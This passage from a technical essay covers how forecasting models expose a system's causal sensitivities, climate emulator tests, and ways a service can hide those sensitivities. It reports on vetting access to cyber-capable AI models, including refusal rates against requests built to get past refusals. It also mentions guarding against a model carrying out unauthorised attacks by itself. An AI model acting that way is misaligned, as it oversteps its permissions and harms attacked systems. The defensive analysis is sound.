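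The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must do well after every intervention that sets or shifts a variable regardless of the other variables' values, and after random mixtures of these interventions. It must know which intervention has taken place. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision may affect the payoff but nothing else in the environment. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that does well after fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model.

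The theorem does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because it doesn't explain how an agent could become so capable. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn the model from them, so no agent trained on them can be sure to do well after all the interventions. A forecaster tested only on ordinary days does not meet the theorem's conditions. But a forecaster that also stays accurate when people change the system in many ways has to contain the causal information that someone looking for the system's weak points would want.

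Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the argument to agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can observe and eventually reach from any other. The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of as many as $n$ steps, and it must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

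$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent again makes a choice, this time between two goals that it cannot pursue together. Its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. If the agent's success rate on goals of up to 101 steps is at least 90 per cent of the best possible, a true probability of 0.5 can be estimated to within about 0.07. For a true probability of 0.001, the error could be nearly five times the probability itself. So even a capable agent may know little about rare events, including some weak points.

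Richens and colleagues also proved that one cannot infer anything definite about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that only pursues goals it can reach in the next step, even if it chooses perfectly. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem assumes that a decision does not change the environment, but a published forecast often does. If drivers hear that a road will be congested, some take another route. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of this effect, in which the distribution of outcomes depends on the predictive model.

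Suppose the delay on a road will be $30 - 0.5f$ minutes when the published forecast is $f$ minutes. A forecast of 30 leads to a delay of 15. If the forecaster then publishes 15, the delay is 22.5, and publishing 22.5 leads to a delay of 18.75. With repeated updating, the forecasts approach 20, which is accurate because it causes a delay of 20. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the delay was $30 - 1.5f$, the accurate forecast would be 12, but repeated updating would move the forecasts further from it. A forecast of 13 would lead to a delay of 10.5, and publishing 10.5 would lead to a delay of 14.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

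Once the forecast has settled at 20 minutes, every record contains a forecast of 20 minutes and a delay of 20 minutes. The records would look the same if drivers ignored the forecast and the delay were always 20 minutes. The forecaster therefore cannot tell from them what would happen if the service published a different number or stopped publishing. As with $x_1$ and $x_2$ on their line, the forecaster could learn the effect only if the forecast and the delay varied in some other way.

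Some systems have more than one accurate forecast. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, depositors may keep their money in the bank, and it may survive. Either forecast would be correct, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one, even though the choice determines whether the bank fails.

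## Estimating responses to intervention from passive records

Records of a system that no one has intervened in can sometimes show what an intervention would do. They could not when $x_1$ was always exactly −50 times $x_2$, because neither variable ever moved without the other. Random shocks can make the two move separately.

Suppose each step of the two-variable example also adds a shock to each variable:

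$$\text{next } x_1 = 0.9\,x_1 + 5\,x_2 + e_1, \qquad \text{next } x_2 = 0.8\,x_2 + e_2.$$

The shocks average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the present state. If $A$ is the table of the four coefficients, the rule is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + e_t$. Multiplying both sides by the present state and averaging over a long record gives

$$\langle x_{t+1}x_t^{\mathsf T}\rangle = A\,\langle x_tx_t^{\mathsf T}\rangle + \langle e_tx_t^{\mathsf T}\rangle.$$

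The last term is zero because the shocks are unrelated to the present state. The term on the left is the *lag-one covariance* $C_1$, which measures how each variable's next value varies with each present value. The average next to $A$ is the *lag-zero covariance* $C_0$, which compares present values with each other. Therefore

$$A = C_1C_0^{-1}.$$

If both shocks have a variance of 1, a long record gives

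$$C_0=\begin{pmatrix}2250.5 & 39.68\\ 39.68 & 2.778\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_1=\begin{pmatrix}2223.8 & 49.60\\ 31.75 & 2.222\end{pmatrix},$$

and $C_1C_0^{-1}$ recovers 0.9, 5, 0 and 0.8. Nobody has to push anything to learn the coefficient 5.

Comparing the next $x_1$ with today's $x_2$ alone would give $49.60/2.778 = 17.9$. When $x_2$ is high, it has usually been high for a while, so $x_1$ is already high too. Multiplying by $C_0^{-1}$ corrects for this correlation.

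A hundred steps are enough to estimate the 5 with a typical error of about 0.07. If the shocks to $x_2$ were a hundred times smaller, we would need about 750,000 steps for the same accuracy. With no independent variation, as on the line, $C_0$ has no inverse. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because we have assumed that the records contain the whole state and that the shocks are unrelated to it.

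### Hiding one variable

If the records contain only $x_1$, the formula becomes a ratio of two numbers, $2223.8/2250.5 = 0.99$. A push to $x_1$ then seems to fade by about 1 per cent per step, when it actually fades by 10 per cent. The estimate of 0.99 is too high because the unrecorded $x_2$ keeps pushing $x_1$ in the same direction for several steps.

This model still forecasts well, accounting for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the next $x_1$. Adding the previous value of $x_1$ as an input halves the squared error of the forecast, because a recent rise in $x_1$ is a sign that $x_2$ is high. But the improved model is worse at predicting the effect of an intervention, because a push to $x_1$ counts as another sign of high $x_2$. The model predicts that a push of 1 will grow to about 1.7 in the next step, when it will actually shrink to 0.9.

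Hiding $x_1$ instead would not cause this problem, because $x_1$ never affects $x_2$. Records of $x_2$ alone correctly show that a push to $x_2$ fades by a fifth per step.

### The fluctuation-dissipation relation

The covariance formula is a special case of the *fluctuation-dissipation relation*, which connects a system's natural fluctuations with its average response to a small push. The *response operator* $R_{kj}(t)$ is the average change in variable $k$ at time $t$, per unit of a small push to variable $j$ at time zero. In the two-variable example the operator is $A^t$, so the response of $x_1$ to a push to $x_2$ after six steps is again 13.5.

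Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, uses the response operator to predict the effect of any small force that varies over time. If $f_j(t)$ is the force on variable $j$, the average change in variable $k$ is

$$\delta\langle x_k(t)\rangle = \sum_j\int_0^t R_{kj}(\tau)\,f_j(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The formula treats a lasting force as a series of small pushes and adds up the remaining effect of each. Suppose someone adds 0.1 to $x_2$ at every step. Three steps after the first push, the pushes made three, two and one steps earlier have raised $x_1$ by 1.09, 0.85 and 0.5, or 2.4 in total. If the force continues, $x_1$ eventually settles 25 higher.

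To estimate the response operator without pushing anything, an analyst can reweight the records. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of the system's ordinary states. If someone raised variable $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ in every state, the new density would be approximately

$$\rho(x)\left(1-\delta\,\frac{\partial\ln\rho}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

The pushed states are therefore ordinary states in slightly different proportions. For a single variable with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a push of 0.1 amounts to counting records at $x=1$ as 1.1 records and those at $x=-1$ as 0.9. Averaging what happened next with these weights gives

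$$R_{kj}(t)=-\left\langle x_k(t)\,\frac{\partial\ln\rho}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x(0)}\right\rangle.$$

For a normal distribution this reduces to $C_tC_0^{-1}$, where $C_t$ is the covariance between present values and those $t$ steps later.

The derivation relies on three conditions. The recorded variables must include everything that affects the future, as with the earlier bound on errors in predicted effects. The push must be small enough for the approximation to hold. The system must also vary enough naturally in the direction of the push. If a system never leaves a thin sheet of states, like Lorenz '63 without noise, its record contains no states like those that a push off the sheet would produce.

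The response operator also avoids much of the trouble that chaos causes for gradients, because it is an average over many starting states. Two individual forecasts may soon become unrelated, but the average over a large set of pushed states can still differ only slightly from the average over the same states without the push.

### Learning the probabilities

The difficult part is estimating the slope of $\ln\rho$, which statisticians call the *score*. The usual shortcut is to assume a normal distribution. Falasca notes that this assumption often predicts average responses well even when the system is nonlinear, but predicting changes in the spread of outcomes may require a better estimate of the score.

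Some generative models can supply the score, because they learn it in order to produce realistic samples. *Response Theory via Generative Score Modeling* (2024) trains such a model on time series from three dynamical systems and uses its score in the fluctuation-dissipation formula. *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (2025) estimates the score by adding small random displacements to the recorded states, grouping the displaced states and averaging the displacements in each group. The average points away from where records are dense, so $\ln\rho$ rises in the opposite direction. This method suits systems whose main behaviour involves only a few variables.

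Estimating the score more accurately cannot make up for a missing variable. If $x_2$ is hidden and the shocks are normal, the distribution of $x_1$ is exactly normal, so the analyst could know the score perfectly and still get 0.99 instead of 0.9.

### An emulator with and without the full state

Falasca tested how this problem affects neural networks. He used a system of three variables with random shocks, whose equations have the same general form as those for large-scale flows in the air and ocean. He trained a network on ten million steps of all three variables, then gave one variable a small push in both the network and the original system. The network closely reproduced the average response of all three variables and reproduced the response of their variance fairly well. It also responded accurately to a slowly growing force that was absent from its training data.

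A linear model predicted the averages reasonably well but predicted no change in variance, which can be a serious omission. For example, if a push leaves the average temperature unchanged but increases the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5 °C, the chance of a day more than 5 °C above average rises from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, assuming a normal distribution.

Falasca then made two of the variables much faster than the third and gave the emulator data on only one. It had to be the slow one, because random noise can stand in for the combined influence of fast variables on a slow one. He compared two versions, one with noise of constant strength and one whose noise depended on the state. Their average responses to a push looked the same, and both faded too slowly, as in the example with $x_2$ hidden. But the version with state-dependent noise got the change in variance roughly right, while the one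 with constant noise missed it, a difference that checking only the average would not have revealed.

Averaging the data over ten steps before training removed some of the memory left by the hidden variables. The version with state-dependent noise then closely matched the peak of the variance response. The averaging worked because the hidden variables were about a hundred times faster than the visible one. Timescales in the real climate are not so clearly separated, so researchers must choose variables and averaging periods to suit a particular question. Falasca knows of no general rule for making these choices from data alone.

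### Adding physical and causal constraints

In *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, Falasca and Zanna (2026) examined whether constraining emulators makes their responses more accurate. Their physical constraint allows the nonlinear part of the network to move energy between variables but not create it. Their causal constraint uses the fluctuation-dissipation relation to estimate which variables affect each other within one step, then penalises the network for relying on any other links. In the two-variable example, this penalty would discourage the network from using $x_1$ to predict the next $x_2$.

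The first test used a six-variable model of atmospheric flow. A network without constraints had about the same training error as the constrained ones and ran stably when undisturbed, but a small push made it unstable. The constrained networks stayed stable, and the one with both constraints predicted responses best.

A second test used a noisy version of Lorenz-96 with 20 variables in a ring, each with a different constant force. This time all the networks reproduced the effects of a small push on the mean and the variance. Falasca and Zanna then applied a lasting force about ten times as large as the natural variability of any one variable. The unconstrained network remained stable but made much larger errors than the others. The physical constraint was enough to predict the mean accurately. Adding the causal constraint improved that prediction only slightly, but clearly reduced the error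 in the variance, even though the estimated causal links included a false one and left out two real ones.

The constraints therefore helped the networks extrapolate to a force far outside their training data, where the fluctuation-dissipation relation gives no guarantee. But these systems were favourable cases, because each emulator had data on every variable and the training records were between one million and ten million steps long.

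For El Niño, Falasca and Zanna had only 792 months of sea surface temperature and height. They considered this record too short to identify causal links, so they used only the physical constraint. Over 12 months, the emulator's responses agreed with the covariance formula in their broad pattern but not in detail. Adding terms that gave the emulator a memory of its past errors improved the match considerably. They then used the emulator to estimate effects over ten years, for which the covariance formula is too noisy.

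Falasca and Zanna regard the agreement as meaningful because the two estimates use different methods, but both rely on the same variables, so they can share an error. With $x_2$ hidden, the covariance formula implies that 77 per cent of a push to $x_1$ remains after six steps. The true figure is 53 per cent, so an emulator that matched the formula perfectly would also be wrong.

### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

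Climate scientists want to know how warming in different parts of the ocean changes the amount of energy Earth loses to space. Warming the western tropical Pacific tends to increase the loss, partly because it leads to more low cloud further east, which reflects sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific thins the low cloud there and has the opposite effect.

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, used ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to study this question. ACE2 predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and from prescribed sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide. The version they used was trained on a reconstruction of weather since 1940, which it reproduces well. They warmed and cooled 109 patches of ocean by up to 2 °C, one at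 a time, for 12 simulated years each.

The resulting map had roughly the right pattern, with opposite effects in the western and eastern Pacific. But when Van Loon and colleagues combined it with observed sea temperatures to reconstruct the past, the reconstruction did not show the expected increase in energy loss as the oceans warmed. An older version of the emulator produced a noisy map with the wrong sign in some regions, yet its reconstruction was closer to those of physics-based models, perhaps because its errors cancelled out. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the regional effects are right.

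Nobody knows the true map, and the weather reconstruction has the wrong trend in this energy balance, so the failure may not be entirely due to how ACE2 learned. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* by training ACE2 on a physics-based model and running the same patch experiments in both. The emulator took 2.3 days on one graphics processor, while the physics-based model would take 331 days on the eight computer nodes they used for comparison.

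ACE2 now reproduced the historical trend, but only about two-thirds of the year-to-year variation. The correlation between its map and the physics-based model's was 0.53. Random variation between years explains part of the mismatch, but in several regions, especially the northeastern tropical Pacific, the differences were too large to be explained this way. The net effect of a patch is also hard to get right because large gains and losses in different regions nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues suspect that the 51 years of training data contained too few patterns of sea temperature, and they do not yet recommend the emulator as a substitute for the physics-based model.

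They also kept carbon dioxide constant in both the training data and the experiments. In real records, carbon dioxide rises as the oceans warm, so an emulator can attribute the effects of one to the other. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that an earlier version of ACE2 predicted that land would cool if the sea warmed everywhere while carbon dioxide stayed on its historical path.

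Clark and colleagues solved this by creating new data from nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed steadily while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these runs could handle changes in sea temperature or carbon dioxide alone, although it was trained on about 25 per cent fewer samples than its predecessors. Because the simulations came from a physics-based model, the emulator also inherited that model's errors.

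Known physics can sometimes replace the experiment. In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) hold a trained emulator's carbon dioxide input fixed, add the gas's direct effect on the atmosphere from a known formula, and retrain the emulator on the original data to predict the rest. The two-variable example shows why this can work. Every record on its line satisfies next $x_1 = 0.8x_1$ and $x_2 = -x_1/50$. If we know from theory that $x_2$ contributes $5x_2$, which equals $-0.1x_1$ on the line, the remainder must be $0.9x_1$, as in the true rule.

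This method reduced the overall error by 18 to 32 per cent in climate simulations where carbon dioxide departed sharply from its usual relationship with sea temperature. It depends on the formula being right and on carbon dioxide having no other direct effect. If theory had wrongly given a coefficient of 3 in the example, the remainder would have been $0.86x_1$, and the model would have fitted every record just as well.

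### Why someone has to turn the knob

A method for controlling chaos shows the limit of what records can provide. *Controlling Chaos* (1990), by Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke, describes how to hold a chaotic system near an unstable state with tiny adjustments to a setting such as a voltage. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to such states on its own, so its records show where they are and how the system moves away from them. The controller waits until the system comes close to the chosen state, then adjusts the setting at each step to bring it back.

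Suppose $d$ is the distance from the unstable state and $p$ is a small change in the setting. Near that state,

$$\text{next } d = -1.8\,d + b\,p.$$

Without control, each step reverses the deviation $d$ and makes it 1.8 times as large. Changing the setting by $p = 1.8d/b$ would remove the deviation in one step. The records determine the 1.8, but if the setting has never changed, $p$ is zero in all of them and they contain no information about $b$. To find $b$, the experimenter has to change the setting slightly and measure how far the system shifts.

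A rough measurement of $b$ is often good enough. If $b$ is 0.5 but the controller assumes it is 1, the deviation still shrinks by a tenth at each step. But if $b$ is −1, the same controller multiplies the deviation by 3.6 at each step, which is worse than doing nothing.

The fluctuation-dissipation relation has the same limit. Because the heat in a layer of air varies naturally, the relation might show how a storm responds on average to extra heat there. Someone planning to seed the storm also needs to know how much heat a given amount of silver iodide would release into it. That depends on the equipment and the cloud, and the relation cannot be used to estimate it, so it has to come from an experiment or known physics.

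### Deciding whether passive data are enough

An analyst can use these checks before relying on passive records:

1. **Identify what the intervention changes.** If it moves a recorded variable by a known amount, passive records may be enough. If it turns a knob that has never moved, measure the knob's effect or derive it from a mechanism that has been tested elsewhere.
2. **Look for missing variables.** Add earlier values to the forecasting model. A large improvement suggests that the state is incomplete. No improvement proves little, because a hidden cause that varies independently from week to week, as storm warnings might, would not show up this way.
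3. **Measure the independent variation.** Predict the variable to be changed from all the other recorded variables. If almost nothing is left over, the records say little about changing it alone.
4. **Compare the push with natural fluctuations.** The combination of values after the push should be one that occurs in the records, even if each value is ordinary by itself. A lasting force can leave this range gradually, although each step is small.
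5. **Split the record.** Estimate the response separately from each half, and stop at the forecast length where the two estimates no longer agree.
6. **Check the outcome that matters.** If the concern is floods or blackouts, test the predicted change in spread or in extreme events as well as the average.
7. **Find a real change for comparison.** A past policy change or a different climate can expose errors that ordinary forecasts hide. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) does this for ocean emulators by switching between pre-industrial conditions and those of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, and reports that measures of skill do not reliably predict how well an emulator responds. The reference there is still a climate simulation, so this checks the emulator against another model instead of the real ocean.

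## Offering forecasts while withholding sensitivities

A developer who wants to offer forecasts without helping anyone find a system's weak points could change the model or restrict what users can ask or see. Restrictions are easier to add to a model that already works. But a forecast's sensitivity to the starting state is how much the forecast changes when that state changes, so anyone who can get accurate forecasts from enough different starting states can work it out.

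### Same forecasts, same sensitivities

Suppose two programs forecast $x_1$ six steps ahead in the two-variable example. One applies the rule six times, so its code contains the coefficient 5. The other computes $0.53x_1 + 13.5x_2$ directly, without using that coefficient. Raising $x_2$ by 1 raises both forecasts by 13.5. Rewriting either program as a neural network or encrypting it would not change that effect as long as it returned the same forecasts.

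The general argument takes one line. If two forecast maps $F$ and $G$ give the same result from every starting state, then for every step $h$

$$\frac{F(s+h)-F(s)}{h}=\frac{G(s+h)-G(s)}{h},$$

so their slopes are also equal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two such networks functionally equivalent and points out that their gradients do not depend on how someone built them. Some explanation tools, such as DeepLift, can give different attributions for functionally equivalent networks. A developer might therefore change what such a tool reports without changing a single sensitivity. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its own attributions depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, provided that the causal diagram and the rules connecting the inputs stay the same.

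The argument requires the two maps to agree at every state around $s$. The three rules that agreed on the line $x_1 = -50x_2$ had different sensitivities because they disagreed away from it. The maps must also agree exactly, because ripples too small to matter in a forecast can still change its slopes completely. A developer could add such ripples on purpose, but they would barely alter the predicted effect of a larger push.

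### What forecasts alone reveal

Let $F(a)$ be the model's exact forecast when some input has the value $a$, and suppose the service returns a rounded or noisy number $\tilde F(a)$ that is within $e$ of it. A user can still estimate the slope by finite differences from the forecasts for $a$ and $a+h$. If the second derivative of $F$ is at most $M$ in size, then

$$\left|\frac{\tilde F(a+h)-\tilde F(a)}{h}-F'(a)\right|\le\frac{2e}{h}+\frac{Mh}{2}.$$

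The first term arises because each returned number can be off by $e$, and the second because the slope can change between $a$ and $a+h$. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) gives a general version for estimates that use more than two points.

If a service rounds the next $x_1$ to the nearest 0.1, $e$ is 0.05. The two-variable example is linear, so $M$ is zero. With a step of 1, the bound is 0.1, so two queries are enough to find the coefficient 5 to within 0.1. A step of 10 would reduce the bound to 0.01.

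Rounding hides the slope better when the response is curved, because a large step then adds its own error. The bound on the slope error is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{e/M}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{eM}$. For the forecast $x^2$ at $x = 1$, with the same rounding, the best step is about 0.32. The service returns 1.0 and 1.7, which gives a slope of 2.2 instead of 2. For random noise, *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) gives a similar rule, in which the best step also grows with the square root of the ratio of noise to curvature.

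The bound on the slope error grows only with the square root of the rounding error. To double the bound, the service has to make its forecasts four times coarser, so honest users lose accuracy faster than someone looking for weak points does. Someone who wants to know the effect of a realistically sized push doesn't need the slope, because subtracting the forecast without the push from the forecast with it gives the model's predicted effect to within $2e$. Rounding therefore reliably hides only effects that barely show up in the forecast anyway. If the service instead adds fresh random noise to each answer, the noise tends to average out over many queries, so the service also needs a query limit.

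### Limiting the questions

A query limit protects a system with many inputs much better than one with few. Changing each of the 230,000 numbers on the Iniki grid in turn to estimate the forecast's sensitivity to it takes 230,001 forecasts, or more than six years at 100 a day. If the service returns one number per query and the user knows nothing about storms, then after testing 100 small random changes to the grid, the best combination of them would typically have about $\sqrt{100/230{,}000}$, or 2 per cent, of the largest possible effect. Reaching half of the largest effect would take around 57,500 such changes.

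Real users already know something about the system. A meteorologist who suspects that moisture in one place matters can test the idea by comparing two forecasts. Users also learn far more per query from a service that returns the whole forecast state than from one that returns a single number. Winkler and Denhard found fast-growing perturbations in Pangu-Weather using only 96 perturbed forecasts and no gradients.

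A stricter service would accept no inputs from users and publish only forecasts from the system's actual state, as public weather services do. Users would again have only passive records, which reveal sensitivities only if the starting states vary enough. For the Iniki grid, daily forecasts would take 630 years just to match the number of inputs, although physical knowledge would reduce the number of forecasts needed.

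Most members of the public lose nothing when a model's starting state is fixed, because they want to know tomorrow's weather, not how it would change if today's conditions were different. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a power grid operator's model, because the operator has to ask, as a saboteur would, what happens if a particular line fails.

The table compares these restrictions with vetting, where the service gives full access only to people it has approved.

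| Restriction | What it hides | What users can still learn | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradients | The quick way to compute all sensitivities at once | Any single effect, from two forecasts | Fitting starting conditions to observations takes far more runs |
| Rounded or noisy outputs | Effects about as small as the rounding or noise | Larger effects | The forecast loses the same detail |
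| Query limit | Most of the sensitivities, if there are many inputs | The effects of a few suspected inputs | Large ensembles and scenario studies become impossible |
| Fixed starting states | Effects of changes that do not occur naturally | Whatever natural variation reveals | No what-if questions |
| Vetted users | Everything from outsiders, nothing from approved users | Approved users can learn everything | Delays, checks and mistaken refusals |

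A service can combine several of these restrictions. Rounded forecasts from fixed starting states, for example, would reveal very little about a large system. But none of the restrictions guarantees a limit on how much a determined user can learn, so a developer might look for one that does.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a random calculation can depend on any one part of its input. It is usually used to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the idea to image classifiers, with pixels in place of people. If a classifier is differentially private with respect to a small number of pixels, changing that many pixels can alter its output probabilities only by a limited amount.

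For a forecast, the condition is that for every permitted perturbation $p$, every starting state $s$ and every range of values $S$,

$$P(\text{forecast from } s \text{ falls in } S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{forecast from } s+p \text{ falls in } S).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the forecast has almost the same probability of falling in any given range with or without the perturbation, so a single forecast reveals almost nothing about the perturbation's effect.

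The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) explains that the 2018 method, PixelDP, adds it to the input or to a layer inside the network. The average size of the noise is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that a permitted perturbation can change the value to which the noise is added. A forecasting service could add such noise to its output. In the two-variable example, a push to $x_2$ of up to 1 can change $x_1$ by up to 13.5 six steps later, so hiding that effect requires a $\Delta$ of 13.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is on average as large as the largest effect it hides.

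No cleverer method can avoid this loss of accuracy. From the states $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the correct forecasts are 0 and 13.5, so no single forecast can be within 6 of both. Suppose the service is within 6 of the correct answer with a probability of at least $q$ from each state. By the privacy condition, a forecast from $(0, 0)$ must then also fall within 6 of 13.5, the wrong answer, with a probability of at least $q\,e^{-\varepsilon}$. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

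$$q\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the service can't guarantee a forecast within 6 of the truth more than 73 per cent of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 52 per cent, hardly better than choosing between the two answers by coin toss.

Repeated queries require more noise in each answer, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. To keep the total at 1 over 100 queries, the service could give each an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, but the noise would then average about 1,350. Protecting only against pushes of up to 0.01 would require a hundredth of the noise, but would offer little protection against a push of 1.

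Image classifiers have an easier task, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone changes a few pixels, so a classifier can ignore those changes without losing useful information. In a forecast, a small change to the starting state may change the actual outcome, and the privacy condition applies to natural changes as well as deliberate ones. Training a model with differential privacy is a different technique, which protects the training data but would not by itself hide the model's sensitivities from users.

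### Defences that only hide gradients

Rounding a forecast to the nearest 0.1 makes it a step function. Its gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so a search that follows gradients makes no progress. Changing $x_2$ by 1 still changes the forecast by 13.5, but the developer might conclude from the failed search that nothing can change it.

Designers of image classifiers often made this mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. The defences had no mathematical guarantees but supposedly withstood attackers who knew the model's code and parameters. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, randomly varying, or too large or small to use. Athalye and colleagues found that attackers could overcome defences of this kind.

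Later work supports their warning. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that the harmful perturbations still exist in such a network and are only harder to find, and that it is difficult to tell whether a defence has removed weak points or just made them harder to find. One strong sign of hidden gradients is that attacks using only the model's outputs succeed where attacks using its gradients fail. An attacker who also has the gradients should do at least as well, so the gradients must be misleading.

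By 2022, researchers commonly checked new defences against a list of five signs of obscured gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the list misses some cases, so a defence that passes may still have obscured gradients. In the defences they studied, which add random noise inside the network, much of the apparent protection often came from obscured gradients, and the models remained vulnerable to stronger or specially designed attacks.

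PixelDP's guarantee, by contrast, holds however the attacker searches, because it limits how much the output probabilities can change. The password hash in the pump program leaves the weak point in place but makes it hard to find, and no one knows how to build a weather model that does the same.

Despite these results, a forecasting service still has reason to withhold gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined defences meant to withstand attackers who had the whole model, whereas a service that keeps its code and parameters private can also limit queries. Without gradients, computing every sensitivity of a large model can take years instead of minutes.

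### Restricting who can ask

In software, developers of AI models rely heavily on vetting. A model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find inputs that make the code fail, and software companies want that help as much as attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had done this with a new model before.

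OpenAI took a less restrictive approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released widely in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first, then to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

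OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows where such restrictions apply by reporting how often different versions of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | Approved defenders (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
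| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved specialists (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on this test, so most of the restriction came from refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. But a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of it with further training, on two of OpenAI's other tests. One was finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. The other was turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, where GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the test's standard setting.

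Specialised training can make a model more capable as well as more willing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) covers a version of Astra that went to selected Daybreak Red customers in November. OpenAI says this version outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse.

A refusal changes the service's map from inputs to outputs, but only for requests that the model recognises as forbidden. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A service also cannot withhold all knowledge of weak points from the people it helps to repair them, because they have to know where the flaw is.

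Staged access therefore limits who can use an ability without removing it from the model, so OpenAI has to protect the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model's parameters and monitoring of its use inside the company. OpenAI also has to guard against Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks by itself, which vetting users does not prevent. A stolen account could also give an outsider its owner's access, so Daybreak combines identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations with hardware security keys for individual users.

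In return, defenders can use the full capacity. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. The restrictions hinder others. OpenAI warns that its safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models.

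Some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. The size of the disadvantage depends on how good those models are, but restricting access can only keep a capability from people who have no comparable model. Google has already published the code and parameters of GenCast, so restricting a forecasting service built on it would not keep the model's sensitivities from anyone who can run it.

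## Training or designing a forecaster without vulnerability-finding capacity

Restrictions on access stop working once someone has a copy of the model. A developer who wants to publish a model, or fears it might be stolen, would have to make it hard to use for finding weak points in the system it forecasts, even for someone with all its code and parameters. Whether that is possible depends on what the developer tries to leave out.

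### Four parts of finding a weak point

Suppose a saboteur wants to use a model to work out which power lines to cut to black out a city. This takes four things, which a model can have or lack separately:

- The *forecast map* predicts what the grid will do from a given state.
- *Knowledge of interventions* covers how a deliberate cut differs from the failures in the records. If lines have failed mostly in storms, after operators had already reduced the load on them, the records may reveal little about a cut on a calm day.
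- A *search procedure* chooses which combinations of lines to try.
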